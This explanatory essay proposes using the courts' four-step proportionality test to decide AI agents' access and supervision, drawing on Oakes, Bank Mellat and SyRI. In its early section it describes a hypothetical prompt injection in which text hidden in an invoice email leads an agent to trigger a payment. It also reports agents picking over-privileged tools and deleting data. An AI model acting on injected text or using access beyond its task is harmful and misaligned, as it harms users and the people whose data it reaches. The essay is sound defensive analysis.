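# Using the legal proportionality test to decide what permissions an AI agent gets

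## What an agent's permissions are and what a proportionality review asks

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a measure that limits people's rights goes further than its purpose can justify. The test asks four questions in a fixed order. Organisations that use AI agents face a similar decision. An agent needs access to data and software to do anything useful, but the same access can harm the people whose data and accounts it reaches. Organisations could decide how much access to give, and how closely to supervise its use, by applying the same four questions to each request.

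An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to achieve a goal. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) gives the example of an agent that arranges business travel. The agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks the exchange rate and the state of the roads and railways, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. It carries out steps that a chatbot could only describe.

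### How a tool call reaches a real system

A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a payment. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, a developer first gives the model a list of the available operations and the required form of each input. The model then produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The model cannot run the operation itself, so ordinary program code runs it and returns the result. The model then either makes another request or finishes.

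Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the month's invoices in a shared inbox. The model requests a search for messages containing the word "invoice", and the program runs the search and returns forty results. The model then requests the messages one at a time until it can write the summary.

Each request an agent makes can be checked before it takes effect. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, treat this as the point where access decisions belong. They treat a model's choice to call a tool as only a proposal, and separate software has to decide whether the call goes ahead. The organisation using the agent does not always control that software. For some tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the customer's program usually sees the call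 only after it has finished.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

The mail server in the example requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is calling. The agent can present the manager's credential or its own. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for issuing such tokens, calls the first impersonation and the second delegation. The service cannot tell an impersonating agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and its token can name both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it.

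The standard allows impersonation to be limited in scope and time, even to a single use, but everyday practice is looser. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials. Others run the agent inside their own account on their own computer, where it has broad access and can pass for the user. Both practices make it hard to establish afterwards who did what. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them.

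*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes short-lived identities that exist for one task or session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers MiniScope, a system in which an intermediary keeps the reusable credentials and the agent never sees them.

The choice affects how narrow a permission can be. If the agent has the manager's password, the mail server will let it do whatever the manager may do, and another program between the agent and the server has to enforce any tighter limit.

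### The dimensions of a permission

A permission, or grant, is a decision that lets an agent perform certain operations on certain resources, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "Access to email" leaves most of these details unspecified. The invoice task shows how much a narrow version of that grant can differ from a wide one.

| Dimension | Narrow grant | Wide grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mail search and mail reader | Mail, payments, file storage, web browser |
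| Operations | Read | Read, send, delete |
| Arguments | Messages from listed suppliers, this month | Any search, any recipient |
| Data returned | Sender, amount, due date | Full text and attachments |
| Duration | Until the summary is finished | Until somebody remembers to withdraw it |
| Passing on | Not allowed | The agent may give its access to other agents |

Common permission systems handle arguments badly. OAuth, the standard behind many requests to let an app use an online account, expresses permissions as "scopes". Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the task, so it allows an agent to send a summary to a stranger as well as to the manager. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a permission include details of the particular transaction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for similar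 precision about data, such as read-only access to specific rows of a database.

Permissions also multiply when a program requests one token for several scopes at several services. The program is then requesting every scope at every service, which Jones and colleagues describe as the Cartesian product of the two lists. A request for three scopes at four services covers twelve rights, even if the task needs only four.

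A token's lifetime need not match the task's, so the token can remain valid after the task is finished or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues would therefore make authority depend on the state of the task as well as on time.

A list of permissions can look modest but give an agent a lot of power. An assistant that can read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts may work out relationships that none of the four reveals alone. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve somebody else's request to open it. A reviewer who looked only at what that agent can read would miss its power to grant access. The same concern applies when an agent can pass on its own access, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests separate "meta-permissions" to govern which permissions an agent may give to others.

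### Access and autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person approving or watching each step. It is distinct from access, which is what the agent can reach. An agent connected to all of a company's accounts and its main bank account has very wide access, but it has almost no autonomy if a finance officer must approve every call before it runs. An agent that sorts photographs in a single folder overnight, with nobody watching and no connection to anything else, has a lot of autonomy and very little access.

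The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from human approval of an agent's actions to autonomous action in response to an input. But "autonomy" has no settled meaning. Parisel uses it to describe an agent's reach rather than its supervision, meaning the authority that can arise when the agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence.

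Considering an agent's access separately from its supervision gives an organisation two ways to reduce a risk: it can narrow the access or supervise the agent more closely. Narrower access may make the agent fail at part of its task. Closer supervision takes up somebody's time, and it protects people only if the supervisor reads the requests for approval.

### Why unused access matters

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. The extra access can do harm only if an agent does something its user didn't ask for, and there are two main reasons to expect this to happen.

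One is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads steer it away from its user's request. The agent receives the user's instructions and the untrusted content together and may act on either. Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example based on the invoice task. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices, and one of the messages contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service has checked the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email. If no agent in the chain had held a credential for payments, the hidden text could still have spoiled the summary, but it could not have caused a payment.

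Agents can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. NIST warns that agents working from broad instructions can try unexpected routes to a goal and, given broad access, can delete entire datasets or codebases. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. In over 30% of cases, six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges even though a less privileged one would have sufficed. This is fairly direct evidence against leaving an agent with a wide set of tools and trusting it to pick one with only the privileges it needs.

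Narrow permissions reduce the harm that a given mistake or attack can cause, but they do not remove either danger. An agent with read-only access to data can still leak it if the agent also has some way to transmit it, and NIST notes that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential.

### The four questions

A proportionality review starts from an interference, which is the effect on someone's rights or interests that needs justifying. The reviewer then takes four questions in order:

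1. Is the purpose of a kind that could justify such an effect? (legitimate aim)
2. Does the measure help to achieve that purpose? (suitability)
3. Would a less harmful measure achieve it as well? (necessity)
4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm that remains? (balancing)

The owner of a block of flats wants a camera in the entrance hall because somebody keeps stealing parcels. Preventing theft is a legitimate aim, unlike finding out which tenants have overnight guests. A camera pointed at the parcel shelf, rather than at the boiler, could help catch the thief. If a locked parcel box would stop the thefts equally well without filming anyone, the camera fails the third question and the review ends. If there is no room for a box, the owner still has to weigh a few lost parcels against a permanent record of when every resident comes and goes, and may have to accept the thefts.

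A review of an agent's access assesses the grant of permissions instead of the camera. The grant affects the people whose data and accounts the agent can reach, such as the suppliers and employees whose messages are in the shared inbox. Much of the reasoning would be the same without an agent. The AEPD observes that an office assistant who arranged the same trips would use the same data and services, so an organisation can first analyse the job as if a person or an outside agency were doing it, then consider what the agent changes.

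Writers on AI have applied the test to related problems. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) uses the European Union's version to consider how much testing of AI models the law can justify. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) discuss a problem closer to agent permissions in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They argue that when an online platform limits the access of a user's agent, the restriction should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means available.

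Pattison and colleagues want the platform to justify its restriction because the restriction burdens the user, whereas a permission review requires a justification for the access itself because the access burdens other people. The "least restrictive" limit is the one that burdens the agent's user least, and the "least intrusive" permission is the one that burdens the affected people least. These aims can conflict, since a permission that exposes less of the inbox may also leave the manager with a poorer summary.

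### Least privilege, capability control and the full review

Security engineers already have a principle for deciding on access, called least privilege, which holds that a program or person should have only the permissions its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes it as well established but rarely achieved. Capability control starts from what an AI system could do, rather than from its job, and limits what it is able to do regardless of its goals or instructions. For example, an agent running on a machine with no network connection cannot send data out, even if sending it would be useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines the two for agents, extending least privilege from trimming permissions to restricting capabilities and isolating the environment in which the agent runs.

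Least privilege roughly corresponds to the third question of the review. It does not determine whether the job is worth doing given the access it requires, which is the subject of the first and fourth questions. Capability control can rule out a disastrous outcome regardless of the job, but it helps little in choosing between two permissions that are both within the limit.

Official guidance on agents is still general. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint advice with five partner agencies from the United States and four other countries. TechInformed reported that the agencies told organisations to avoid broad or unrestricted access and to begin with low-risk tasks. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict. In November 2026 the NIST centre responsible, NCCoE, was still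 inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

A full proportionality review of an agent's permissions is so far only a proposal, though parts of it exist in data protection law, access control research and recent security systems for agents. The order of its steps is modeled on the test courts use. The review would begin by identifying whose interests count and who has to justify the request. The person asking would then state the purpose and show that the access serves it. The next steps would be to find the least intrusive permission that still does the task and to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. The reviewer would only then set the agent's autonomy and check the request against ceilings, which are limits fixed in advance that apply however useful the task is. Someone must have the authority to make these decisions, and software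 must enforce them, keep a record and bring the grant back for review when the task changes.

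## How courts apply the proportionality test

The proportionality test began in the late nineteenth century, when Prussian administrative courts started to ask whether a police order went further than its purpose required. After the Second World War, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to legislation. Its Pharmacy judgment of 1958 concerned a Bavarian law under which a new pharmacy could open only if the area needed one and existing pharmacies would not suffer. The court accepted the state's aim of protecting public health but struck down the restriction, because the state could protect patients by regulating how pharmacies made and sold medicines, without shutting qualified people out of the trade.

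The test then spread beyond Germany. In *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, Jackson (2015) describes it as a general principle among constitutional courts and international tribunals worldwide, and says the German and Canadian courts particularly influenced its structured form. Courts in Germany, Canada and Israel work through the questions in sequence. South Africa's Constitutional Court considers much the same questions but has rejected a fixed sequence in favour of an overall assessment.

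Australian courts adopted the structured test late. The country's constitution has no bill of rights, and its courts had used proportionality mainly to test the limits of parliament's power to legislate. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), four of the seven High Court judges adopted a structured version for laws that burden political communication. They asked whether such a law is suitable, necessary and "adequate in its balance".

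Jackson gives a practical reason for keeping the questions in order: a court can often avoid the hardest part of the review, which is weighing a public benefit against a person's rights. If the measure does not serve its purpose, or a milder one would be enough, the case ends there. The court reaches the final stage only when the purpose and the right really conflict. A court that assesses everything at once loses this advantage, because an important aim can then make up for a badly chosen measure.

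### The presumption of trafficking in R v Oakes

Canada's version of the test comes from *R. v. Oakes* (1986), a Supreme Court of Canada drug case. Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, then found $619.45 when they searched him at the police station. Oakes said he had bought ten vials for $150 for his own use and that the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. Prosecutors charged him with possession for the purpose of trafficking.

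Section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act divided a trial for possession for trafficking into two parts. The prosecution first had to prove possession beyond reasonable doubt. If it succeeded, the law presumed that the accused intended to traffic, and the accused had to prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that they did not. Possession carried a maximum of seven years in prison, and possession for trafficking carried a maximum of life.

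The court first asked whether section 8 limited a right. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees the presumption of innocence. If an accused person raised a reasonable doubt about whether he meant to sell the drugs but could not show that he probably meant to keep them, section 8 still required the court to convict him. It therefore limited the right.

The Ontario Court of Appeal had combined the question of whether a law affects a right with the question of whether that effect is justified. The Supreme Court of Canada insisted on separating them, because otherwise a law with a good purpose could appear not to affect the right at all, and the government would never have to justify the effect. A reviewer deciding an AI agent's permissions could make the same mistake by concluding that reading employees' messages does not affect the employees because the task is worthwhile.

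Once the court had found that section 8 limited a right, the government had to justify the limit on the balance of probabilities, the same standard the section had imposed on Oakes. The court said it would apply that standard rigorously. It expected "cogent and persuasive" evidence of what would happen with and without the limit, and wanted to know what alternatives the legislators had. It allowed that some points might be too obvious to need evidence.

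A government's aim must relate to concerns that are "pressing and substantial" before it can justify limiting a Charter right. The court easily found that reducing drug trafficking met this standard, pointing to decades of concern in Canada and to international treaties on narcotics.

Section 8 failed at rational connection, the Canadian name for suitability. The court required a rational link between the proved fact, possession, and the presumed fact, an intention to traffic. Someone with a very small quantity of a drug may well have no intention of selling it. The presumption applied regardless of quantity, so it risked convicting people of trafficking who were guilty only of possession. The court therefore declared section 8 of no force or effect, without considering whether a milder law would have worked or whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

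Lawyers have questioned whether the court chose the right stage of the test. A presumption that makes convictions easier could plausibly reduce trafficking, even if it also convicts some innocent people. Mathen, in *Rational Connections*, notes that the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg would have decided the case at minimal impairment, the Canadian name for necessity. Mathen defends the court's approach but agrees that the flaw it found was a kind of overbreadth, meaning that the law covered people it had no good reason to cover.

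Later Canadian cases made rational connection much easier to satisfy. In *R v Chaulk* (1990), the court considered the presumption that every defendant is sane. A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, so a jury may have to convict despite a reasonable doubt. *Oakes* involved a similar risk, but the court upheld the rule in *Chaulk*, reasoning that prosecutors would otherwise find it nearly impossible to prove sanity.

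According to *Section 1*, Department of Justice Canada's guide to the case law, rational connection now requires only that it be "reasonable to suppose" that the limit may further the goal. The law need not do so in every case. A presumption no longer has to make sense internally at this step, so section 8 might well pass this step today and fail a later one.

A review of permissions also depends on whether overbreadth counts at the suitability stage or only at the necessity stage. Access to a whole inbox helps an agent find invoices, so it passes a lenient suitability test even though most of the messages are irrelevant. A reviewer who uses the lenient test has to rely on the necessity stage to remove the excess access.

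### How Edwards Books relaxed "as little as possible"

*Oakes* required a measure to impair the right "as little as possible". Almost any law would fail this requirement if courts applied it literally, because a lawyer with enough time can nearly always think of a slightly milder law. The Supreme Court of Canada faced this problem in *R v Edwards Books and Art* in December 1986, less than ten months after *Oakes*.

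The case concerned an Ontario law that required most shops to close on Sundays so that retail workers would share a day of rest. The law burdened shopkeepers who observed a Saturday sabbath, because they lost two days' trade while their competitors lost one. The law exempted some small shops that closed on Saturdays, but larger shops had to close on Sundays even if their owners were equally religious. A wider exemption would have burdened religion less but left more employees working on the common day off.

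The majority upheld the law, holding that a legislature dealing with a complicated problem may choose among reasonable compromises and that courts should not demand perfection. Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test* describes the change as a move from a "precise line" to a reasonable margin. Justice Wilson dissented, objecting that the law protected some people and not others who held the same belief. She thought this compromise undermined the law's goal.

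According to the Department of Justice Canada, later judgments require the government, under the relaxed standard, to show that its measure lies within a range of reasonable alternatives and that no less harmful measure would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The government should also present evidence of why it did not choose less intrusive measures that would have been equally effective. A record of consulting the people affected can help.

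The words "real and substantial" matter because alternatives rarely work exactly as well as the original. Suppose an agent with access to a whole shared inbox would find every invoice, while an agent limited to messages from listed suppliers would find 98% of them. On a strict reading of necessity, the wide permission passes because the narrow one is less effective, and the reviewer must decide at the balancing stage whether finding the other 2% justifies exposing everyone else's messages. On the Canadian reading, the wide permission fails at necessity because the narrow one still achieves the aim in a real and substantial way.

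Most Canadian laws that fail the proportionality test fail at the minimal impairment stage. Laws rarely pass every earlier stage and then fail at balancing, the last one. In guidance current to December 2024, the Department of Justice Canada identifies *R v K.R.J.* (2016) as the only case in which the Supreme Court found that a law had done so. That law applied new restrictions to sexual offenders whose crimes predated it. Few laws have failed at the rational connection stage either. About 25 years after *Oakes*, Mathen described the cases decided at that stage as "vanishingly few".

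Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, compared Germany and Canada in 2007 and found that balancing, the final stage of the test, was far more important in Germany. Canadian judges also weigh interests to some extent when they decide whether an alternative is good enough, because they have to judge how much of its aim the government can fairly be asked to give up.

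### The four questions in Bank Mellat

British courts use a very similar test. In October 2009, the UK Treasury ordered financial institutions to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order cut the bank off from UK financial markets. The bank challenged it, and the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case in June 2013 in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)*.

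Lord Sumption, for the majority, called for "an exacting analysis of the factual case" that the government puts forward. As the UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes the passage, the court then has to determine:

1. whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
2. whether the measure has a rational connection to that objective;
3. whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure;
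4. whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, given the answers so far and the severity of the consequences.

The Treasury's aim of hindering nuclear proliferation was plainly important, but its measure singled out one bank. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the judgment noted that any bank might unknowingly help to finance weapons, and that comparable Iranian banks still had access to the market. The majority found the distinction between the banks arbitrary and irrational, and the measure as a whole disproportionate.

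This way of testing a measure applies easily to software permissions. If a company bars one agent from its customer records because of a risk, but three other agents that pose the same risk keep their access, the bar does little to reduce that risk. The reviewer should ask for a reason to bar that agent that doesn't apply to the other three.

Lord Reed dissented, but the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) treats his judgment as the best guide to the test. In his version of the necessity question, a court asks whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective. This wording is close to the Canadian one. The judges largely agreed on what to ask but still disagreed about the result.

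### American tests that stop at necessity

US courts apply several tests that overlap with proportionality but omit parts of it. The most demanding, strict scrutiny, applies to limits on certain fundamental rights and to laws that classify people by race. The government must show that the law serves a "compelling" purpose and is narrowly tailored to it. To decide whether a law is narrowly tailored, courts examine how closely it fits its purpose and often consider whether less restrictive means would achieve that purpose.

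| Question | Canada | United Kingdom | US strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Pressing and substantial | Important enough to limit a fundamental right | Compelling |
| Suitability | Rational connection | Rational connection | Close fit, as part of narrow tailoring |
| Necessity | No more harm to the right than reasonably necessary | No less intrusive measure available | Less restrictive means, as part of narrow tailoring |
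| Balancing | Benefits outweigh harmful effects | Fair balance | No separate stage |

The American column has no entry for the stage Jackson calls "proportionality as such". Under strict scrutiny, courts ask whether a law's purpose is compelling and whether the government could pursue it less harmfully. If the answers favour the government, the law stands, and courts do not go on to compare how much the law advances its purpose with how much it harms the people it burdens.

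Narrow tailoring alone leaves out even more, because it can show that a law covers too many people but not whether the law's purpose is worth pursuing. A search for the least restrictive means only compares the available options with one another, so it produces an answer even if every option is terrible. Least privilege has the same gap, since it can identify the narrowest permissions an agent needs for a task even if granting them would be terrible.

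Another American test does weigh costs and benefits but gives no priority to the right. *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) concerned the hearing a person should receive before the government ends disability benefits. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the person's interest; the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including its administrative costs. Jackson objects that this resembles a cost-benefit calculation, in which the right to a fair hearing is one quantity among others. Under the Canadian test, the right prevails unless the government can justify limiting it.

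An organisation reviewing permissions can easily end up using the *Mathews* approach. It compares the value of the hours an agent would save with the estimated cost of a leak, and grants access if the savings are larger. This gives the interests of the people whose data the agent would read no more weight than the organisation's own finances.

Some American judges have moved towards the wider test. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to lie about military medals. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, asked whether the restriction was proportionate, an approach he associated with intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. Jackson argues that US courts should use proportionality moderately more, but not everywhere. For free speech in particular, firm rules can protect a right better than a fresh assessment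 in each case.

### SyRI, a system with access to almost any data

*Oakes* concerned a criminal law, and *Bank Mellat* concerned a financial sanction. The Dutch SyRI case is closer to the problem of AI permissions because it concerned software with wide access to personal data. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, helped the government look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It flagged people for investigation but did not act on its findings, so it was not an AI agent in the sense used here.

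van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how a SyRI project worked. Public bodies such as the tax authority, benefit agencies and municipalities sent files to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities of people who matched the model and sent their information to the ministry responsible for social affairs, which looked for further connections.

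The risk model awarded points for indicators, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance, and flagged anyone whose score passed a threshold. Officials could keep the resulting risk report for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it. They did not publish the model, the algorithm, or the method the ministry used to examine the results.

Civil rights groups sued the state, and The Hague District Court (2020) reviewed the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. An interference must have a basis in law, pursue one of the aims the article lists and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, gives national authorities some room, called the margin of appreciation, to decide what is necessary.

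Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem, citing uncontested figures of €153 million for social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion for welfare fraud. The claimants argued that the projects had achieved little and that stricter checks on applications would be a better solution. The court rejected both arguments. It did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and it found too little evidence that stricter checks would make the system unnecessary. A court following *Oakes* would have expected the government to provide more of that evidence.

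The legislation failed when the court weighed SyRI's aims against its effect on private life and looked for safeguards. One problem was the amount of data the law covered. It listed 17 categories, and the court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data outside them. Each public body decided whether supplying its own files was necessary, but no independent party reviewed the combined data before a project began. The court did not accept the separate checks as a substitute for an overall review.

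That finding applies to an agent connected to several services. The owners of the calendar, mailbox and payroll database may each approve a request for sound reasons, but nobody has reviewed the requests together.

The other main problem was secrecy. The state said that SyRI used only a "simple decision tree" to compare existing records. It refused to disclose the risk model, even to the court, arguing that fraudsters could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court could not verify the state's description of the system. It accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

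The secrecy harmed people directly, since they could hardly contest a risk report if they did not know that it existed or how the system had produced it. It also weakened the state's justification. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would draw biased links from low income or an immigrant background. Without information about the model, the court could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk, so it could not conclude that the interference was proportionate.

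The court refused the claimants' request for an order to disclose the model, and said that further legal safeguards might have compensated for the lack of insight into it. Developers of commercial AI models also keep many details secret. On the court's reasoning, an organisation that can't explain how an agent chooses its actions would need to offer something else that a reviewer can check, such as tight limits on the data or a complete record of what the agent did.

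The judgment deprived the SyRI provisions of binding effect but left a more general law on data sharing in place. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the judgment depended heavily on the circumstances and that little can be concluded from it about automated fraud detection in general. The judgment comes from a court of first instance, which considered necessity and balance together rather than in turn. It supports using proportionality to examine a system's access to data more strongly than it supports asking the test's questions in a strict order.

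### How strictly to look and how much room to leave

The four questions leave open how strict a reviewer should be in judging the answers. Courts vary their strictness in two ways, and anyone who borrows the test has to make the same choices.

The intensity of review is how strictly the court examines the case, including how much evidence it demands. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada tied this to the seriousness of the matter, borrowing the English judge Lord Denning's phrase that proof should be "commensurate with the occasion". The Department of Justice Canada explains that courts expect scientific or social science evidence where it exists, but may accept reason and logic where nobody could produce it. When a measure barely affects a right, the government may need no studies.

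Deference is the extent to which a court accepts the decision-maker's own judgement. A court that defers may accept a measure it would not have chosen, as the majority did in *Edwards Books*. Canadian courts defer more when a legislature has to settle competing claims or choose between conflicting studies. They defer less in criminal cases, where the state is the opponent of the person whose right it limits, and very little when a law restricts the right to vote.

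A court can review a law fully and still allow the legislature some latitude, as The Hague District Court did with the SyRI legislation. It deferred to the legislature in accepting that the system was needed, but it did not fill gaps in the state's evidence about safeguards.

Canadian courts also treat general laws differently from individual decisions. Since *Doré v Barreau du Québec* (2012), when an official uses a discretionary power in a particular case, courts have usually asked whether the decision strikes a proportionate balance and falls within a range of acceptable outcomes, rather than applying the full *Oakes* test. The Supreme Court has denied that this is a weaker test, and it still expects officials to take the affected right seriously.

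A company could divide the work in the same way. It could examine its general policy on agents closely, using evidence and looking for alternatives, then give managers some latitude in applying it to particular tasks. That latitude would be dangerous if the policy were vague, because each decision might look reasonable while the agents' overall access kept growing.

Courts' reasons for deferring to legislatures apply only partly to decisions about an AI agent's permissions. Courts defer partly because legislators are elected and partly because they have expertise in complicated policy. A manager who wants an agent to summarise invoices has no mandate from the suppliers whose messages the agent will read. The manager does know what a usable summary looks like, so a reviewer has good reason to trust the manager's view of whether a narrower permission would still do the job, but not the manager's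 view of how much the suppliers should have to put up with.

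## Deciding whose interests the review protects and who must justify what

A reviewer has to identify the interference before asking whether it is justified. In court this is usually clear, because a government has restricted someone who objects. It is less clear for an agent's permissions, because granting access affects the people whose data and accounts the agent can then reach, while refusing it deprives the user of help. The reviewer has to choose which of these effects needs justifying, and that choice determines who must give reasons and what happens if the reasons are weak.

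### One request, two answers

Suppose the manager with the shared inbox asks for an agent that can read all of it. The company's security team offers an agent that can read only messages from listed suppliers. The inbox also holds messages from employees about sick leave and pay, so the wider permission exposes much more. Nobody has measured how many invoices the supplier list would miss or tried a middle option, such as moving the personnel messages to a folder the agent can't open.

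| | The permission is the interference | The restriction is the interference |
|---|---|---|
| Who must justify it | The manager, to the suppliers and employees | The security team, to the manager |
| Legitimate aim | Finding the month's invoices | Keeping employees' messages private |
| Suitability | Does reading the inbox help to find invoices? | Does the supplier list keep personnel messages from the agent? |
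| Necessity | Would the listed suppliers' messages be enough? | Would a closed folder protect employees as well? |
| Balancing | Are the extra invoices worth the exposure? | Is the extra privacy worth the missed invoices? |
| Result if nobody knows | Listed suppliers only | Whole inbox |

Both sides pass the first two questions easily but fail at necessity. The manager cannot show that the supplier list would miss many invoices, so the wide permission fails. When the burden is reversed, the security team cannot show that a closed folder would protect employees less than the list does, so the restriction fails. The agent then gets the whole inbox unless the team proposes a milder limit.

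Both reviews consider the same facts, but the evidence is limited, so the burden of proof decides the result. This will often be the case with agents. The AEPD warns that where an organisation doesn't tightly control an agent's environment, a small variation can lead to a different sequence of actions on each run. Testing such an agent beforehand therefore proves less than testing ordinary software would.

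### Data protection law puts the burden on access

When an agent handles personal data, European law requires whoever processes the data to justify doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) starts its quick guide to necessity and proportionality from the position that any processing of personal data, including collecting, storing, using or disclosing it, limits a fundamental right. Using an agent to open an employee's message therefore interferes with that right even if nothing leaks and the employee never finds out.

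The guide has eight steps. The first four assess necessity and the other four assess proportionality:

1. Describe the measure factually.
2. Identify the rights it limits, including any beyond privacy and data protection.
3. Define its objectives.
4. Choose the option that is effective and least intrusive.
5. Assess how important the objective is and whether the measure meets it.
6. Assess how many people the measure affects, what data it uses and for how long, and whether it would allow precise conclusions about their private lives.
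7. Decide whether the measure strikes a fair balance.
8. If it does not, add safeguards, such as a narrower scope, an expiry date or independent oversight.

This order differs from the one courts use. A reviewer following the guide looks for the least intrusive option before asking how much the objective matters, so they may spend time narrowing a permission for a trivial task. The last step suits permissions well because a reviewer can send a request back for redesign, whereas a court usually strikes down a law it finds disproportionate. Safeguards cannot make every measure acceptable, because the guide also requires each measure to respect the "essence" of the rights it limits.

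The EDPS wrote the guide for measures that must comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the guide does not mention agents. Some of its language, such as "sunset clause", suits legislation better than an office software request.

The AEPD's guidance on AI agents places the duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. For the shared inbox, the controller is the company, so the manager may supply the reasons but the company is accountable for them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a controller must also be able to show that it complies.

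The controller must analyse the proportionality of "critical impacts", the AEPD's term for effects that are certain to happen. The AEPD's example is recording everything a person communicates. The recording is certain to affect that person's rights, while a later leak of the recordings is only a risk. A controller can often reduce a critical impact only by changing the processing itself.

Ordinary risk assessment tends to count only what might go wrong, so it can overlook effects that are certain. An agent with access to the whole inbox may be unlikely to leak anything, but it will certainly process employees' messages about sick leave. A reviewer who marks the request "low risk" has assessed only the possible leak. The AEPD treats risks separately and suggests a minimum security threshold for them, called the Rule of 2.

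To illustrate necessity, the AEPD imagines an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list and searching it would expose every other guest. Asking the organiser about that one employee would achieve the same purpose, and cryptographic methods might allow the check without exposing anyone.

According to the AEPD, the company does not need a new legal basis when it introduces an agent that processes exactly the data that a clerk processed before. But an agent may add other processing, for example by sending messages to a model provider or keeping them in memory, and the company needs a legal basis for each addition.

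One possible basis, legitimate interest, works like a short proportionality test. The company must identify its interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. Wanting to use agents would not be enough, because the AEPD does not accept using an agent as a purpose in itself.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also advises organisations not to give an agent information merely because it might be useful later. They need a justifiable reason for the agent to have and use it. The ICO describes managing an agent's access to personal information as equivalent to least privilege.

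That comparison helps engineers, but the two principles protect different interests. Least privilege mainly protects an organisation's own systems, and it also covers access that involves no personal data, such as permission to change source code. The data protection rule protects the people the data describes. A company can reasonably relax least privilege when it alone would bear the loss, but it can't accept a loss of privacy on an employee's behalf.

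The ICO also reports that some of the people it consulted wanted users to choose an agent's access in advance and widen it as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred to give some agents a wide variety of information from the start, because context improves their results. The second approach comes close to reversing the burden of justification, since people's information would be exposed to the agent before anyone had shown that the agent needed it.

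It is awkward in practice to explain to the suppliers' staff why access is justified, because they will not attend the meeting where the company reviews the manager's request. The ICO says organisations must be open about how they use people's information even when they have no direct relationship with them. People cannot exercise their rights if they do not know that anyone is using their data.

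### The case for making platforms justify their limits

Pattison and colleagues start from the user's interests instead. They write about online platforms that block the agents people use to shop, search or manage accounts. They defend three principles, the last of which is the proportionality test.

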